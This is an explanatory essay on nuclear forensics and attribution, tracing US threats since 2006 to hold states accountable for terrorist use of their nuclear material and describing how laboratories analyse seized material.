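# Nuclear forensics and holding states responsible for terrorist use of their material

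## Why a bomb in terrorist hands is a problem for deterrence

Nuclear forensics is the laboratory analysis of nuclear material, or of debris from a nuclear explosion, to learn what the material is, how it was made and where it may come from. The field has had a role in deterrence since October 2006, when North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon and the United States warned that it would hold the country "fully accountable" if its nuclear weapons or material reached others. A government that makes such a threat must be able to identify whose material was used. Attribution, the judgement of who is responsible, combines forensics with intelligence and police work.

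Such a threat is meant to prevent a nuclear explosion by a terrorist group. No group has managed one, though officials have taken the possibility seriously for decades. Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, a study for the Wilson Center, recounts how in 2009 the CIA intercepted an exchange between two Taliban leaders which suggested that the group had "nuclear devices". The report proved unfounded, but it alarmed the whole American policy-making community for a time. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, is a much likelier attack and would do far less damage, most of it economic and psychological. The argument about accountability concerns nuclear explosives because only a small number of states hold the ingredients for them, while hospitals and factories everywhere hold the ingredients for a dirty bomb.

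### Punishment and denial

To deter someone is to persuade them that an act is not worth attempting. Litwak credits the political scientist Glenn Snyder with distinguishing deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, a distinction on which most later writing relies. Punishment works on an adversary's intentions by threatening terrible retaliation. Denial works on the adversary's capabilities, either by keeping the means of attack out of reach or by building defences that make an attack likely to fail.

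Stopping a smuggled bomb at the border looked difficult from the start. In a closed Senate hearing in 1946, a senator asked J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the scientific work on the first atomic bombs, what instrument could find one hidden in a city. "A screwdriver", he answered, to open every crate. A government study in the 1950s, nicknamed after the remark, concluded that nobody could search wide areas for nuclear material, although detectors at ports of entry would work reasonably well. The threat of retaliation was the main protection for American harbours in the Cold War. According to Litwak, analysts expected a smuggled Soviet or Chinese bomb only as the prelude to general war, and the worry abated in the 1960s once the United States had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and hit back. Attribution mattered little because there were two plausible culprits, both with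 cities, armies and governments they wanted to keep.

A terrorist group may have none of these. The White House's *National Strategy for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Terrorism* (2018) gives several reasons why threats of retaliation do not deter such groups: their members do not value human life, including their own, they may lack a sanctuary that an army could occupy or destroy, and they may even welcome retaliation because it rallies support. The lack of a sanctuary is the strongest reason because it does not depend on judgments about how terrorists think. Even if a group's leaders are rational, a state has little to retaliate against when the group holds no territory.

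A terrorist group that holds territory is easier to threaten but may also be better able to build weapons. When the Islamic State (ISIS) held parts of Iraq and Syria, it had something to lose, but Litwak stresses that it had also gained some of the technical means of a state, including the chemistry department of Mosul University.

The White House therefore relies on denial to deter the terrorists themselves. If the materials are hard enough to get, the group may turn its attention elsewhere. The White House reserves punishment for governments and individuals who might help, reasoning that they have more to lose and can weigh the consequences.

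### What a group cannot make for itself

Attention shifts to states because, according to the White House, even the most sophisticated terrorists have so far been unable to produce the materials that a nuclear weapon needs, whereas some chemical weapons require only common ingredients and rudimentary skill.

The first is highly enriched uranium, or HEU. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, counts uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent upwards. Because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical, separating them takes an industrial plant. The second material, plutonium, exists in nature only in traces. A state makes it by irradiating uranium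 in a reactor, then extracts it chemically from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

To judge how much material a bomb-maker would need, inspectors use a measure called a significant quantity. The IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary defines this as the approximate amount at which the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It sets the amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in HEU, which is about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment. The figures allow for material lost in manufacture.

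A bomb can be made with less than the IAEA's "significant quantity" of material, although writers often treat that figure as a minimum. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's number, because it assumes a different adversary. Moore adds that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which an underfunded agency can hardly afford. The IAEA's threshold therefore partly reflects its budget, and the loss of a smaller amount may still matter a great deal.

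The form of the material matters as well as its weight. The IAEA estimates that a maker who starts with plutonium or HEU metal needs about seven to ten days to produce finished bomb components, compared with one to three months if the material is still in irradiated fuel. Those estimates assume that the workshops exist and that someone has already tested the processes. A terrorist group would surely be slower, but if it had the metal it would already be past the stage at which every group so far has failed.

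The stocks from which material could be stolen or sold are large. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that at the beginning of 2025 the world held about 1,240 tonnes of HEU that had not been through a reactor and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. The plutonium alone amounts to some 71,000 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. But few states hold such material. Nine have nuclear weapons, and in 2016 Litwak put the number with weapons-usable material in civilian stocks at about two dozen, down from a Cold War high of 57. Anyone investigating a terrorist bomb would therefore start with a few dozen suspects at most, all of them states with a known government and territory.

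### Three routes from a state to a group

Litwak (2020), in *Managing Nuclear Risks*, sorts the paths to a terrorist bomb into transfer by a state, "leakage" through theft, and construction of a device from material obtained illicitly. Litwak argues that a state is involved on every path, either by deliberate policy or because it failed to keep control. For assigning responsibility, how the weapon or material left the state's hands matters more than whether the group got a finished weapon or built one. A state can fail to keep control in two rather different ways, which together with deliberate transfer makes three routes to distinguish.

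Deliberate transfer means that a government knowingly gives or sells a weapon or material to a terrorist group. North Korea is the country most often suspected of being willing to do this. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, said that its leaders would "sell anything they have to anybody who has the cash to buy it". Litwak attributes the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003 to the fear that Saddam Hussein might acquire a nuclear weapon and pass it on, although no such transfer had taken place.

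Insiders can sell or steal nuclear material without any decision by their government. The White House points to employees of sensitive facilities who sell material and smugglers who move it, and notes that greed may motivate them as easily as sympathy for the terrorists' cause. Analysts worry most about insiders in Pakistan, because militants have tried to infiltrate its nuclear establishment. Pakistan also provides the best-known example of how blurred the line between insider and state action can be. The network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan passed nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Its customers were states, not terrorists, and how much Khan's government knew is still disputed.

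Outsiders can steal material when security is weak, whether from behind a poor lock, from an unguarded store or from a lorry at the roadside. The charge against the state would then be negligent custody, for failing to guard dangerous material to a reasonable standard. After the Cold War, the United States spent two decades helping Russia secure the Soviet stockpile against such theft, until Russia ended the cooperation.

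A kilogram of plutonium has the same composition whether a minister sold it, a technician smuggled it out or a gang cut through a fence to steal it. A laboratory could therefore hardly tell these cases apart, even though the state's blame differs enormously between them.

### What has gone missing

The White House strategy counts at least 18 seizures of weapons-usable nuclear material outside regulatory control since the early 1990s, but does not list them. The closest public check comes from the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which is largely confidential and relies on states to report losses, thefts and finds voluntarily. In a fact sheet covering 1993 to 2018, the IAEA (2019) recorded 12 incidents with HEU and two with plutonium in which trafficking or malicious use was confirmed or likely, and three more with HEU and one with plutonium in which the intent was unclear. These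 also total 18, but the two counts may not cover the same cases.

The headline totals are much larger. States reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), but only 359 of them, nearly 8 per cent, had a likely connection with trafficking or malicious use, and only about 14 per cent involved nuclear material of any kind. Many of the rest involved industrial and medical radiation sources that had been lost, dumped or stolen for scrap. The annual figure rose from 147 incidents in 2024 to 236 in 2025, which the IAEA attributes to states reporting older cases late, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), so the rise does not show a surge in crime. The IAEA (2025) judged that three of the 147 incidents for 2024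 were probably related to trafficking or malicious use.

| Incident and Trafficking Database, 1993–2025 | Incidents |
|---|---|
| All reported incidents | 4,626 |
| Likely connected with trafficking or malicious use | 359 |
| Thefts and attempted thefts | 730 |
| Share of those thefts that happened during authorised transport | almost 55% |

When police find weapons-usable material, they usually find only grams of it. IAEA's *Nuclear Trafficking Latest Statistics Released* describes a typical case from June 2003, when a person was arrested while trying to take 170 grams of HEU, less than one per cent of a significant quantity, across a border. A few seizures have involved kilograms, most recently in 1994. Physics Today reports that most traffickers appear to be opportunists with little planning or technical skill.

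This is only partly reassuring. In three decades of records, no single seizure since the mid-1990s has involved enough material for a bomb, and reported incidents with nuclear material have declined over the long term. But seizures show only the sales that failed, and the IAEA says nobody knows how many succeeded. It also found signs that some of the seized grams were samples from larger unsecured stockpiles, as one would expect from a seller looking for a serious buyer.

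The figures are reasonably good evidence that material has repeatedly gone missing from custody and that the usual motive was money. They are almost useless for judging whether a state has deliberately transferred material, because governments file the reports, and a government that had sold plutonium to terrorists would be very unlikely to report it.

### What a threat against states requires

A threat against states could in principle work on all three routes. It could deter a government from selling and push a careless one to guard its stocks better. Litwak explicitly makes the second point, that fear of punishment may lead states to deny terrorists access to their material. He also sees a tension that policy can manage but never remove, because a government that hears mainly threats has less reason to cooperate with foreigners who offer to help secure its material.

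In either case the threat depends on a sequence of steps, all of which have to hold.

1. Investigators trace the material. They work out what it is and which state produced it, the state of origin.
2. They identify the custodian, whoever last lawfully held the material before its loss. This may be another state altogether, as when one country enriches fuel for a research reactor in a second.
3. Someone judges the custodian's conduct, and decides whether it sold the material, was careless with it or was robbed in spite of decent precautions.
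4. The accusers convince others, at least the allies and major powers whose support or acquiescence they need.
5. Punishment follows, in a form that the accusers are able and willing to carry out.
6. Leaders foresee all of this beforehand, while they can still refuse a sale or pay for better guards.

A threat of punishment that depends on many steps is weaker than it looks, because every step must succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps from tracing to punishment has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the previous ones have. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. That may be enough to deter a ruler tempted to sell a bomb, if the punishment is the end of his regime. The threat gives a ruler less reason to pay for better security against theft, because the theft may never happen. If he puts the chance of a theft that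 ends in an attack at one in a hundred, the chance of punishment falls to about one in three hundred, and he has to weigh it against a cost that is certain and due this year.

Deterrence depends on what leaders believe, so even an excellent forensic laboratory deters no foreign leader who hasn't heard of it, while a strong reputation might make a mediocre laboratory a deterrent. Litwak therefore argues that the United States has an interest in publicising what it can trace.

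This chain might also apply to the weights of AI models, since no part of it is specific to uranium and plutonium. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Their holders might likewise hand them over, lose them to an insider or guard them badly.

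## What the United States has threatened since 2006

A government's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about how it would respond to an attack or other act. American declaratory policy on nuclear terrorism consists of a few sentences, which officials under every president since George W. Bush have repeated with small changes. The changes matter because a foreign government has little else from which to judge whether the warning applies to it, what conduct would be punished, whether that includes unintentional help to terrorists, and what the punishment would be. Between 2006 and 2008, American officials extended the warning to many more governments and many more kinds of help. They have never said plainly whether the help must be intentional, and until 2018 they avoided publicly linking the warning to nuclear retaliation.

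### From users of weapons to their suppliers

Before 2006, the United States publicly threatened whoever used a weapon. In its National Strategy to Combat Weapons of Mass Destruction of December 2002, the Bush administration reserved the right to answer a nuclear, chemical or biological attack with "overwhelming force", including "all of our options". *U.S. Issues Broad Threat to WMD Accomplices* (Boese, Arms Control Today, 2008) reports that a secret presidential directive of September 2002 said "including potentially nuclear weapons" instead of "all of our options". Both versions covered attacks on the United States, its forces abroad, and its friends and allies, but neither passage mentioned a government that supplied a bomb for others to set off.

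In May 2006 Bush administration officials met to discuss whether to close that gap. According to Boese, who relies on a 2007 New York Times report, they considered warning countries that the United States would hold them "fully responsible" if terrorists used their nuclear weapons or material in an attack on American soil. Under such a rule, a state would be liable for its material regardless of what its government had done, so a country whose plutonium had been stolen would be as exposed as one that had sold it. The meeting reportedly ended without a conclusion, and none of the later warnings included this rule.

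Five months later North Korea tested a nuclear bomb, and Bush made a statement within hours. *President Bush's Statement on North Korea Nuclear Test* (White House, 2006) is narrower than the May proposal in almost every respect. It applies only to North Korea, and it covers a "transfer of nuclear weapons or material by North Korea", which is a deliberate act by a government, so a theft from a North Korean store would not obviously count. It is broader in one way, because the recipients could be "states or non-state entities". A sale to Iran would count as much as a sale to al-Qaeda, whether or not it led to an attack on American soil. Bush called such a transfer a "grave threat" to the United States but did not say what holding North Korea "fully accountable" would involve.

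ABC News asked Bush about this later in the month. He said that if American intelligence learned of a coming transfer, the United States would stop it and deal with the ship or aircraft carrying the material. He described retaliation only as "a grave consequence". Associated Press, in *Bush warns N. Korea* (2006), noted that Bush had earlier used the phrase "grave threat" about Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which he then invaded. But Bush also likened the consequence to what North Korea's leader already faced over the test, which at that point was a set of UN sanctions a few days old. A listener in Pyongyang could have taken the warning to mean anything from more sanctions to the end of the regime.

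### The Syrian reactor

The warning was tested within a year. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert of eastern Syria. The following April, US intelligence officials told Congress and reporters that the building had housed a nearly finished nuclear reactor, and that North Korea had helped Syria build it. They said the design resembled that of the reactor at Yongbyon where North Korea makes its plutonium, that the two countries had worked together since the late 1990s, and that construction had begun in 2001. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely was.

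On this account, North Korea supplied mainly know-how and equipment. American officials did not accuse it of handing over a weapon or any plutonium.

The Bush administration had known about the site for months before the Israeli raid. Israel brought its evidence to Bush in the spring of 2007 and asked him to bomb the reactor. Bush declined, and wrote in his memoirs that his intelligence agencies could not confirm that Syria had a weapons programme to go with it. After the raid, his administration stayed publicly silent about North Korea's part for seven months while it continued negotiating with North Korea in the six-party talks, which also included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

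The negotiations also continued after the accusation. On 28 May 2008, Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, told representatives of more than 80 governments that Syria had come close to completing a reactor that could have made plutonium for weapons, but he did not mention who had helped (White House, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Stephen J. Hadley*, 2008). He listed Syria, with Iraq and Libya, among the countries whose proliferation risks the United States had reduced or eliminated. He said the United States would "continue to address the risk" from North Korea through the talks, in which it was asking for a full declaration of nuclear programmes and an end to all proliferation. In October 2008 the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

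The 2006 warning did not plainly fail in this case, because most of the help that officials described came years before October 2006 and could no longer be deterred. The warning might have made North Korea abandon the project. There is no sign that it did, though the public account has much less detail on what North Korea contributed between the warning and the raid. The help may also have fallen outside the warning's terms. Bush had warned against transfers of "nuclear weapons or material", and nuclear material usually means uranium, plutonium and thorium, not reactor parts or engineers. Unless North Korea also supplied the fuel, it could have argued that it had done nothing the warning covered. The customer was also a state, so the case gives no direct evidence about North Korea's readiness to supply terrorists.

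The case is much stronger evidence about enforcement. American officials publicly accused North Korea of giving Syria serious nuclear help a few months before easing North Korea's diplomatic position, and no visible punishment followed. There were respectable reasons for this. The reactor was gone, and Hadley credited the talks in his speech with the shutdown of plutonium production at Yongbyon, where North Korea was disabling the plant. Publicly holding North Korea to account over Syria might have undone that progress. But a government with nuclear weapons will nearly always have something Washington wants, so a future supplier could reasonably expect the same restraint.

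### The wider threat of 2008

Hadley had already announced a much wider warning by the time of that speech. He first gave it at Stanford University on 8 February 2008, in a speech that the White House published as *Remarks by the National Security Advisor, Stephen Hadley* (2008). He said that Bush had approved a new declaratory policy. After repeating the old line about overwhelming force, Hadley said the United States would hold governments, terrorist groups and other non-state actors "fully accountable" if they were "supporting or enabling" attempts by terrorists to get or use weapons of mass destruction. The help could be money, technical knowledge, a safe haven or anything else that made such attempts easier.

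The new warning applied to every government and covered chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. It also covered help with a failed attempt, since the phrase "efforts to obtain" applies even without an attack or a finished weapon. In a June 2008 e-mail to Boese, the US State Department described the focus on people who facilitate terrorist "acquisition or use" as a key element. But the warning was narrower than Bush's 2006 statement in that it covered only help to terrorists. It would not have applied to North Korean help with a second Syrian reactor, for which Washington would have had to rely on the 2006 statement.

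When Hadley repeated the warning in May, he added one word, "individual". He may have had A. Q. Khan in mind, since earlier in the speech he had described how Khan used his government experience to go into business for himself. Hadley also argued, as the White House would in 2018, that terrorists may not be deterrable, "but those they depend on for assistance may well be". Robert Gates, then secretary of defence, repeated the warning in almost the same words in October 2008 at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, and said that better means of tracing nuclear material would strengthen it.

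The punishment remained vague, apparently on purpose. In both speeches, Hadley threatened "overwhelming force" and promised to hold helpers "fully accountable" in adjacent sentences. Boese observed that nothing in the text links the two, so a helper might face the same force as an attacker or something much milder. When he asked the State Department whether the force could include nuclear weapons, it declined to answer. The department said it would "take all factors into account" and that the response could consist of diplomatic efforts, seizures of funds, military action or overwhelming force.

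That list runs from a protest note to the destruction of a country. One argument for such breadth is that the sentence had to apply to both a banker in Dubai and the government of North Korea, and no single penalty suits both. Vagueness also keeps a president from promising something he would later refuse to do. An unnamed former national security official told the trade paper Defense News in 2006 that "a declaratory policy you can't carry out is the worst thing imaginable". But a ruler who wants to believe he would escape serious punishment can assume that the response would come from the mild end of the list.

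### Whether carelessness counts as enabling

To enable something is to make it possible, intentionally or not. If Hadley's sentence has its ordinary meaning, a state that left highly enriched uranium in a shed with a broken lock has enabled whoever took it, and the United States has announced that it will hold that state fully accountable.

The surrounding words suggest that the threat was aimed at states that deliberately help terrorists. It is hard to finance a terrorist group or lend it a weapons engineer by accident, although a weak government may well provide safe haven because it cannot control its territory. At Stanford, Hadley said that the policy should deter anyone who "might be tempted" to pass nuclear weapons to terrorists or to help others do so, and temptation implies a choice. In May, he said that all nations with nuclear weapons have a responsibility to improve their procedures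 and keep their weapons and materials secure, but he did not threaten those that were careless. He included the United States, whose own procedures had failed the year before, when an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country. This duty appears near the beginning of his list of policies and the threat near the end, and he never connected them.

The first Trump administration distinguished more clearly between failing to secure nuclear materials and helping terrorists carry out an attack. In its 2018 strategy against terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, the White House described the security of nuclear materials as "principally the responsibility of the states that hold them". It offered training and equipment to states that lack the means, and where a government lacks the will, it proposed to "convince foreign leaders to uphold their obligations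 under international law". In a separate chapter, it threatened to punish those who "plan, conduct, or facilitate" an attack and hostile governments that might be complicit in mass murder. It threatened private helpers, such as financiers and smugglers, with targeted sanctions and prosecution.

Officials seem to have written the threat with accomplices in mind. Yet they have kept the word "enabling", which is broader than they needed to cover accomplices, and they have not ruled out applying it to a state from which terrorists stole material. That doubt might lead a nervous government to tighten its security, but a complacent one could just as easily decide that the warning is about North Korea. Some writers want Washington to remove the doubt by openly threatening negligent states, a proposal that raises questions of fairness as well as deterrence.

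### Promises to states without nuclear weapons

The wider threat also conflicted with an older promise. In 1978 and again in 1995, the United States declared that it would not use nuclear weapons against countries that have none, unless such a country attacked the United States in association or alliance with a nuclear-armed state. This kind of promise, which diplomats call a negative security assurance, matters to members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that have given up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and do not want such weapons used against them. The Bush administration reaffirmed the promise in February 2002, a few months before the secret directive that contemplated nuclear retaliation for chemical and biological attacks.

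Jean du Preez, a former arms control negotiator for South Africa, told Boese that Hadley's statement was "a clear abrogation" of these assurances. He saw it as the latest of several such steps by the Bush administration. He also doubted that anyone would carry out the threat and asked what would happen if the evidence showed that an al-Qaeda cell in Italy or South Africa had planned the attack.

Dean Rust, who had worked on arms issues at the State Department for more than 35 years, disagreed. He said Hadley's words were "sufficiently ambiguous" about what accountability meant that they contradicted nothing. He also argued that a non-nuclear member of the NPT that deliberately helped terrorists get a nuclear weapon would be breaking at least the spirit of the treaty, "in which case the negative security assurance would no longer apply". The State Department said that the assurances still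 held.

Du Preez was right about the American promise, if it is read as written, but overstated the threat. A nuclear strike on a non-nuclear country that had helped a terrorist group would break the promise, because a terrorist group is not a nuclear-armed state and the exception would not apply. Rust's second argument works only if the exception also requires a country to keep its own side of the bargain, and the exception as Boese reports it has no such condition. But Hadley had not threatened a nuclear strike, and his department colleagues refused to say whether he meant one. This fell short of abrogating the promise, though it is unlikely to have reassured anyone.

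The Obama administration adopted Rust's condition in its 2010 posture review, restating the promise so that it protects non-nuclear members of the NPT that comply with their non-proliferation obligations. Later administrations have kept that form. A government that sold material to terrorists would therefore struggle to claim protection, but one that had only guarded its material badly would have a much better claim, because Rust's argument was about a state that "deliberately aided" the group. For non-nuclear countries with weapons-usable uranium in civilian stocks, the promise's protection depends on whether they sold the material or lost it. The promise never protected North Korea, which had left the treaty before it tested a weapon.

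### The posture reviews and "the ultimate form of retaliation"

Since 2008 the warning has appeared mainly in the Nuclear Posture Review, a public document in which the Pentagon explains what American nuclear weapons are for. The Obama administration's 2010 review renewed the commitment in nearly the same words Hadley had used, including the references to financing and safe haven. A threat that a Republican administration had issued in its final year thus became the policy of a Democratic president who wanted to reduce the role of nuclear weapons.

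The first Trump administration shortened the warning and then went further than anyone had in public. The warning in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) again covers states, terrorist groups and other non-state actors, and commits the United States to holding them fully accountable if they support or enable "terrorist efforts to obtain or employ nuclear devices". It no longer mentions chemical and biological weapons or lists ways of helping terrorists. A new sentence follows, which concedes that nuclear weapons have only a limited role against nuclear terrorism, but adds that adversaries must understand that a terrorist nuclear attack on the United States, its allies or its partners "would qualify as an 'extreme circumstance'" in which the United States "could consider the ultimate form of retaliation".

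The inverted commas around "extreme circumstance" point to the review's own test for nuclear use. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026), the Pentagon states elsewhere in the review that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only "in extreme circumstances to defend the vital interests" of itself, its allies and its partners. By placing a terrorist attack in that category, the Pentagon declared in advance that such an attack could meet that test. The word "nuclear" does not appear before "retaliation", but in a passage about the role of nuclear weapons, the ultimate form of retaliation could hardly mean anything else.

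The threat is still limited. It applies only to an attack, whereas the preceding sentence on accountability also covers efforts to obtain a device. A government caught selling plutonium that police then recovered would face an unnamed punishment, and nothing in the passage suggests a nuclear strike. The phrase "could consider" does not commit a president to anything. The Pentagon also did not say whom the United States would strike, so the harshest punishment that Washington has publicly attached to nuclear terrorism comes with its least precise description of guilt. The obvious target is a state that supported the terrorists, but the Pentagon did not specify this, or whether a state that "enabled" the attack through poor security would qualify.

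The Biden administration used milder language. In its 2022 posture review, it warned North Korea that it would hold the regime responsible for passing nuclear weapons technology, material or expertise to any state or non-state actor, which would cover much of what officials said had gone to Syria. In a March 2023 fact sheet on a presidential memorandum about the same kinds of weapons, the White House called for efforts to "disrupt and hold accountable" those who give material, financial or other support to non-state actors seeking them. The words "fully" and "enabling", used in earlier statements, no longer appear, and the fact sheet names no form of retaliation.

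| Warning | Who could face punishment | For what conduct | Does it require intent? | What punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy of December 2002 | Whoever uses the weapons | A nuclear, chemical or biological attack | The question hardly arises | "Overwhelming force", "all of our options" |
| Bush, October 2006 | North Korea | Transfer of nuclear weapons or material to a state or group | "Transfer" implies it | Unnamed; "a grave consequence" |
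| Hadley and Gates, 2008 | Any state, group or (from May) individual | "Supporting or enabling" terrorist efforts to obtain or use such weapons | Unclear | Unnamed; "overwhelming force" in the sentence before |
| Posture review of 2010 | Any state or non-state actor | The same as in 2008 | Unclear | Unnamed |
| Posture review of 2018 | Any state or non-state actor | Supporting or enabling efforts to obtain or employ nuclear devices | Unclear | After an attack, possibly "the ultimate form of retaliation" |
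| Posture review of 2022, on North Korea | North Korea | Transfer of weapons technology, material or expertise | "Transfer" implies it | Unnamed |
| Memorandum of 2023 | Anyone giving support | Material, financial or other support to groups seeking such weapons | "Support" suggests it | Unnamed |

### The policy in 2026

The 2018 wording is probably still the best guide to what the United States would threaten today. On 3 March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he did not plan a formal posture review. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said that "the declaratory policy and so forth from the first Trump term was very good". He did not mention terrorism in the remarks the magazine reports, but the policy he praised includes the passage on "the ultimate form of retaliation".

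Two days later he told a House committee that the Pentagon was considering a "nuclear strategy" instead. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, reports that Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American strategic forces, previewed the unfinished review at a conference on 5 August. The review is to recommend more options for limited nuclear use, probably with shorter-range and less powerful weapons, and will inform the president's guidance on how to employ the arsenal. Both men confirmed that declaratory policy would not change.

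The argument is about Russia and China, and neither Liang's account nor the criticism in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) mentions nuclear terrorism. But one of Colby's complaints, as Liang reports it, applies to terrorism at least as well. Colby said that some existing options would cause a catastrophe out of all proportion to the dispute or, more plausibly, lead a president to refuse to use them. If someone in a country of millions had sold a few kilograms of uranium, a president might also find "the ultimate form of retaliation" against that country disproportionate and refuse to order it.

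Donald Trump signed the 2026 United States Counterterrorism Strategy on 6 May, according to Small Wars Journal's *2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* (2026). Drug cartels are its top priority, and weapons of mass destruction form a separate category. The strategy describes these weapons, above all nuclear or radiological devices in terrorist hands, as "the most dangerous terrorist threat to America" (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). It emphasizes prevention, and HSToday's *White House Releases 2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* (2026) reports that it calls keeping such weapons from terrorists a "no-fail mission".

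Small Wars Journal quotes a line in the strategy about terrorist groups "often secretly supported by governments who wish to undermine us", but none of these accounts reports a renewed warning to states that might help terrorists get a nuclear weapon. The closest is a pledge of accountability over fentanyl, which the Egyptian news site El Balad reports in *البيت الأبيض يعلن إستراتيجيته السنوية لمكافحة الإرهاب لعام 2026* (2026). That pledge extends to states behind the traffickers, and the administration now treats fentanyl and the chemicals used to make it as weapons of mass destruction.

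Hadley's 2008 warning covered help with any weapon of mass destruction. If that term now includes a street drug, a foreign government has more reason to read "fully accountable" as a routine threat of sanctions. The 2018 review avoids this problem because its warning covers only nuclear devices.

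## What laboratories can learn from nuclear material and bomb debris

Investigators would have to trace the material before anyone could act on the American warnings. They may have an intact sample that police seized from a smuggler, or only dust and gas from an explosion. Intact material is much better evidence because it keeps its chemistry, its texture and usually its packaging, and analyzing it is less urgent. All the real casework on terrorist or black-market material has involved intact samples.

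Laboratories look for signatures, measurable properties such as an isotope ratio or an impurity that narrow down where and how someone made the material. *Nuclear Forensics* (Mayer and Glaser, 2015) divides signatures into two kinds. Scientists can interpret a predictive signature using physics alone. For example, they can work out a sample's age from the amount of a decay product in it. A comparative signature, such as the pattern of impurities in natural uranium, means little until scientists match it with material of known origin. Physics alone can explain much about what a sample is and how it came to be that way, but it can seldom narrow the sample's origin to one plant.

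### From the seizure to the laboratory

In June 2011, police in Chisinau, the capital of Moldova, brought a lead canister to Ionel Balan, a government biochemist. The Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative newsroom, reports that he expected a hoax and handled the canister without gloves or a smock. Inside were about an inch of paraffin wax and a small glass ampoule of blackish powder. He took two readings with a hand-held detector, looked them up in a manual from an American weapons laboratory, and saw that the powder was enriched uranium.

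The International Technical Working Group (ITWG), an informal association of nuclear scientists, police and regulators that dates from the mid-1990s, wrote a model plan for nuclear forensic investigations, which the IAEA published as guidance in 2006. *Case Studies of a Nuclear Forensics Examination* (Smith, 2021) describes the steps. Responders first protect the public and measure the radiation to learn how close they can safely work. They then identify the main radioactive substances with portable instruments, which is enough to tell a stolen hospital source from reactor fuel or weapons-usable uranium. From then on they keep a written record, called the chain of custody, of everyone who holds each item, because a court may otherwise refuse the evidence.

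The laboratory then starts with tests that leave the sample intact, because some later ones use up part of it. The fullest public account of the timetable is *Nuclear Forensics* (2008), a report by a panel of the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science that included several veterans of the American weapons laboratories. In the first 24 hours, staff weigh, photograph and X-ray the item, look for fingerprints and fibres, and measure its radiation. Within a week they examine it under an electron microscope and measure its isotopes. The slower chemical separations and the search for trace impurities take up to a month.

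Most of the early information comes from gamma spectrometry. Many radioactive isotopes give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector that sorts the rays by energy can identify the isotopes in a closed container and estimate their amounts. *Basic characterization of highly enriched uranium by gamma spectrometry* reviews ways to use this method to measure five uranium isotopes and determine a sample's age. It recommends the technique to laboratories that lack a suitable mass spectrometer.

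A mass spectrometer is more precise but needs a small sample, which a chemist usually dissolves first. The instrument gives the atoms an electric charge, separates them by mass and counts the atoms of each mass. It can detect impurities at a few parts per billion.

Both methods normally give an average for the whole sample, which can mislead. Smith describes steel scrap that arrived at European recycling yards with HEU on its surface. Bulk samples contained at most 28.3 per cent uranium-235, but when analysts vaporised single particles with a laser and ran the vapour through a mass spectrometer, they found grains with up to 94.4 per cent. Somebody had evidently handled weapon-grade uranium near the steel, which could not be seen from the bulk measurements. Laboratories therefore examine a powder under a microscope before they rely on a single figure for it.

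Nuclear forensics laboratories also receive ordinary police evidence, which may be mixed with the nuclear material. A fingerprint may lie under a film of uranium dust, or a hair may be in the powder. Kristo, in *U.S. and Russian Collaboration in the Area of Nuclear Forensics*, therefore recommends sending seized items to a laboratory that can handle radioactive material and separate the two kinds of evidence without ruining either. The nuclear evidence mainly helps identify who made the material, while fingerprints, phone records and the dust in a van are more likely to show who was carrying it.

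### What the composition shows

The share of uranium-235 indicates what the uranium was for. Most power reactors use fuel with a few per cent, while weapon designers prefer 90 per cent or more. Laboratories can learn more about the material's past from rarer isotopes.

Uranium-236 hardly exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron without splitting, so a sample that contains it has been through a reactor and was then recovered from spent fuel. It is only a limited clue to which country made the material, because both the United States and the Soviet Union, according to a panel of the American Physical Society and AAAS, saved ore by running much of their uranium through plutonium-production reactors before enriching it. In the panel's computer model, uranium with that history contains about 1.3 per cent uranium-236 after enrichment to 93 per cent, while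 uranium enriched straight from ore contains none.

Uranium-234 may not reliably trace uranium to a mine, though it once looked promising. It makes up about 0.0055 per cent of natural uranium, and this share typically varies by around 10 per cent either way from ore to ore. However, ores from one region can differ as much as ores from different regions, and irradiation or enrichment would probably erase the pattern. Laboratories also cannot easily tell how a country enriched its uranium. The panel found that gas centrifuges and the older gaseous diffusion plants leave almost the same proportions of the minor isotopes, even though they work on quite different physical principles.

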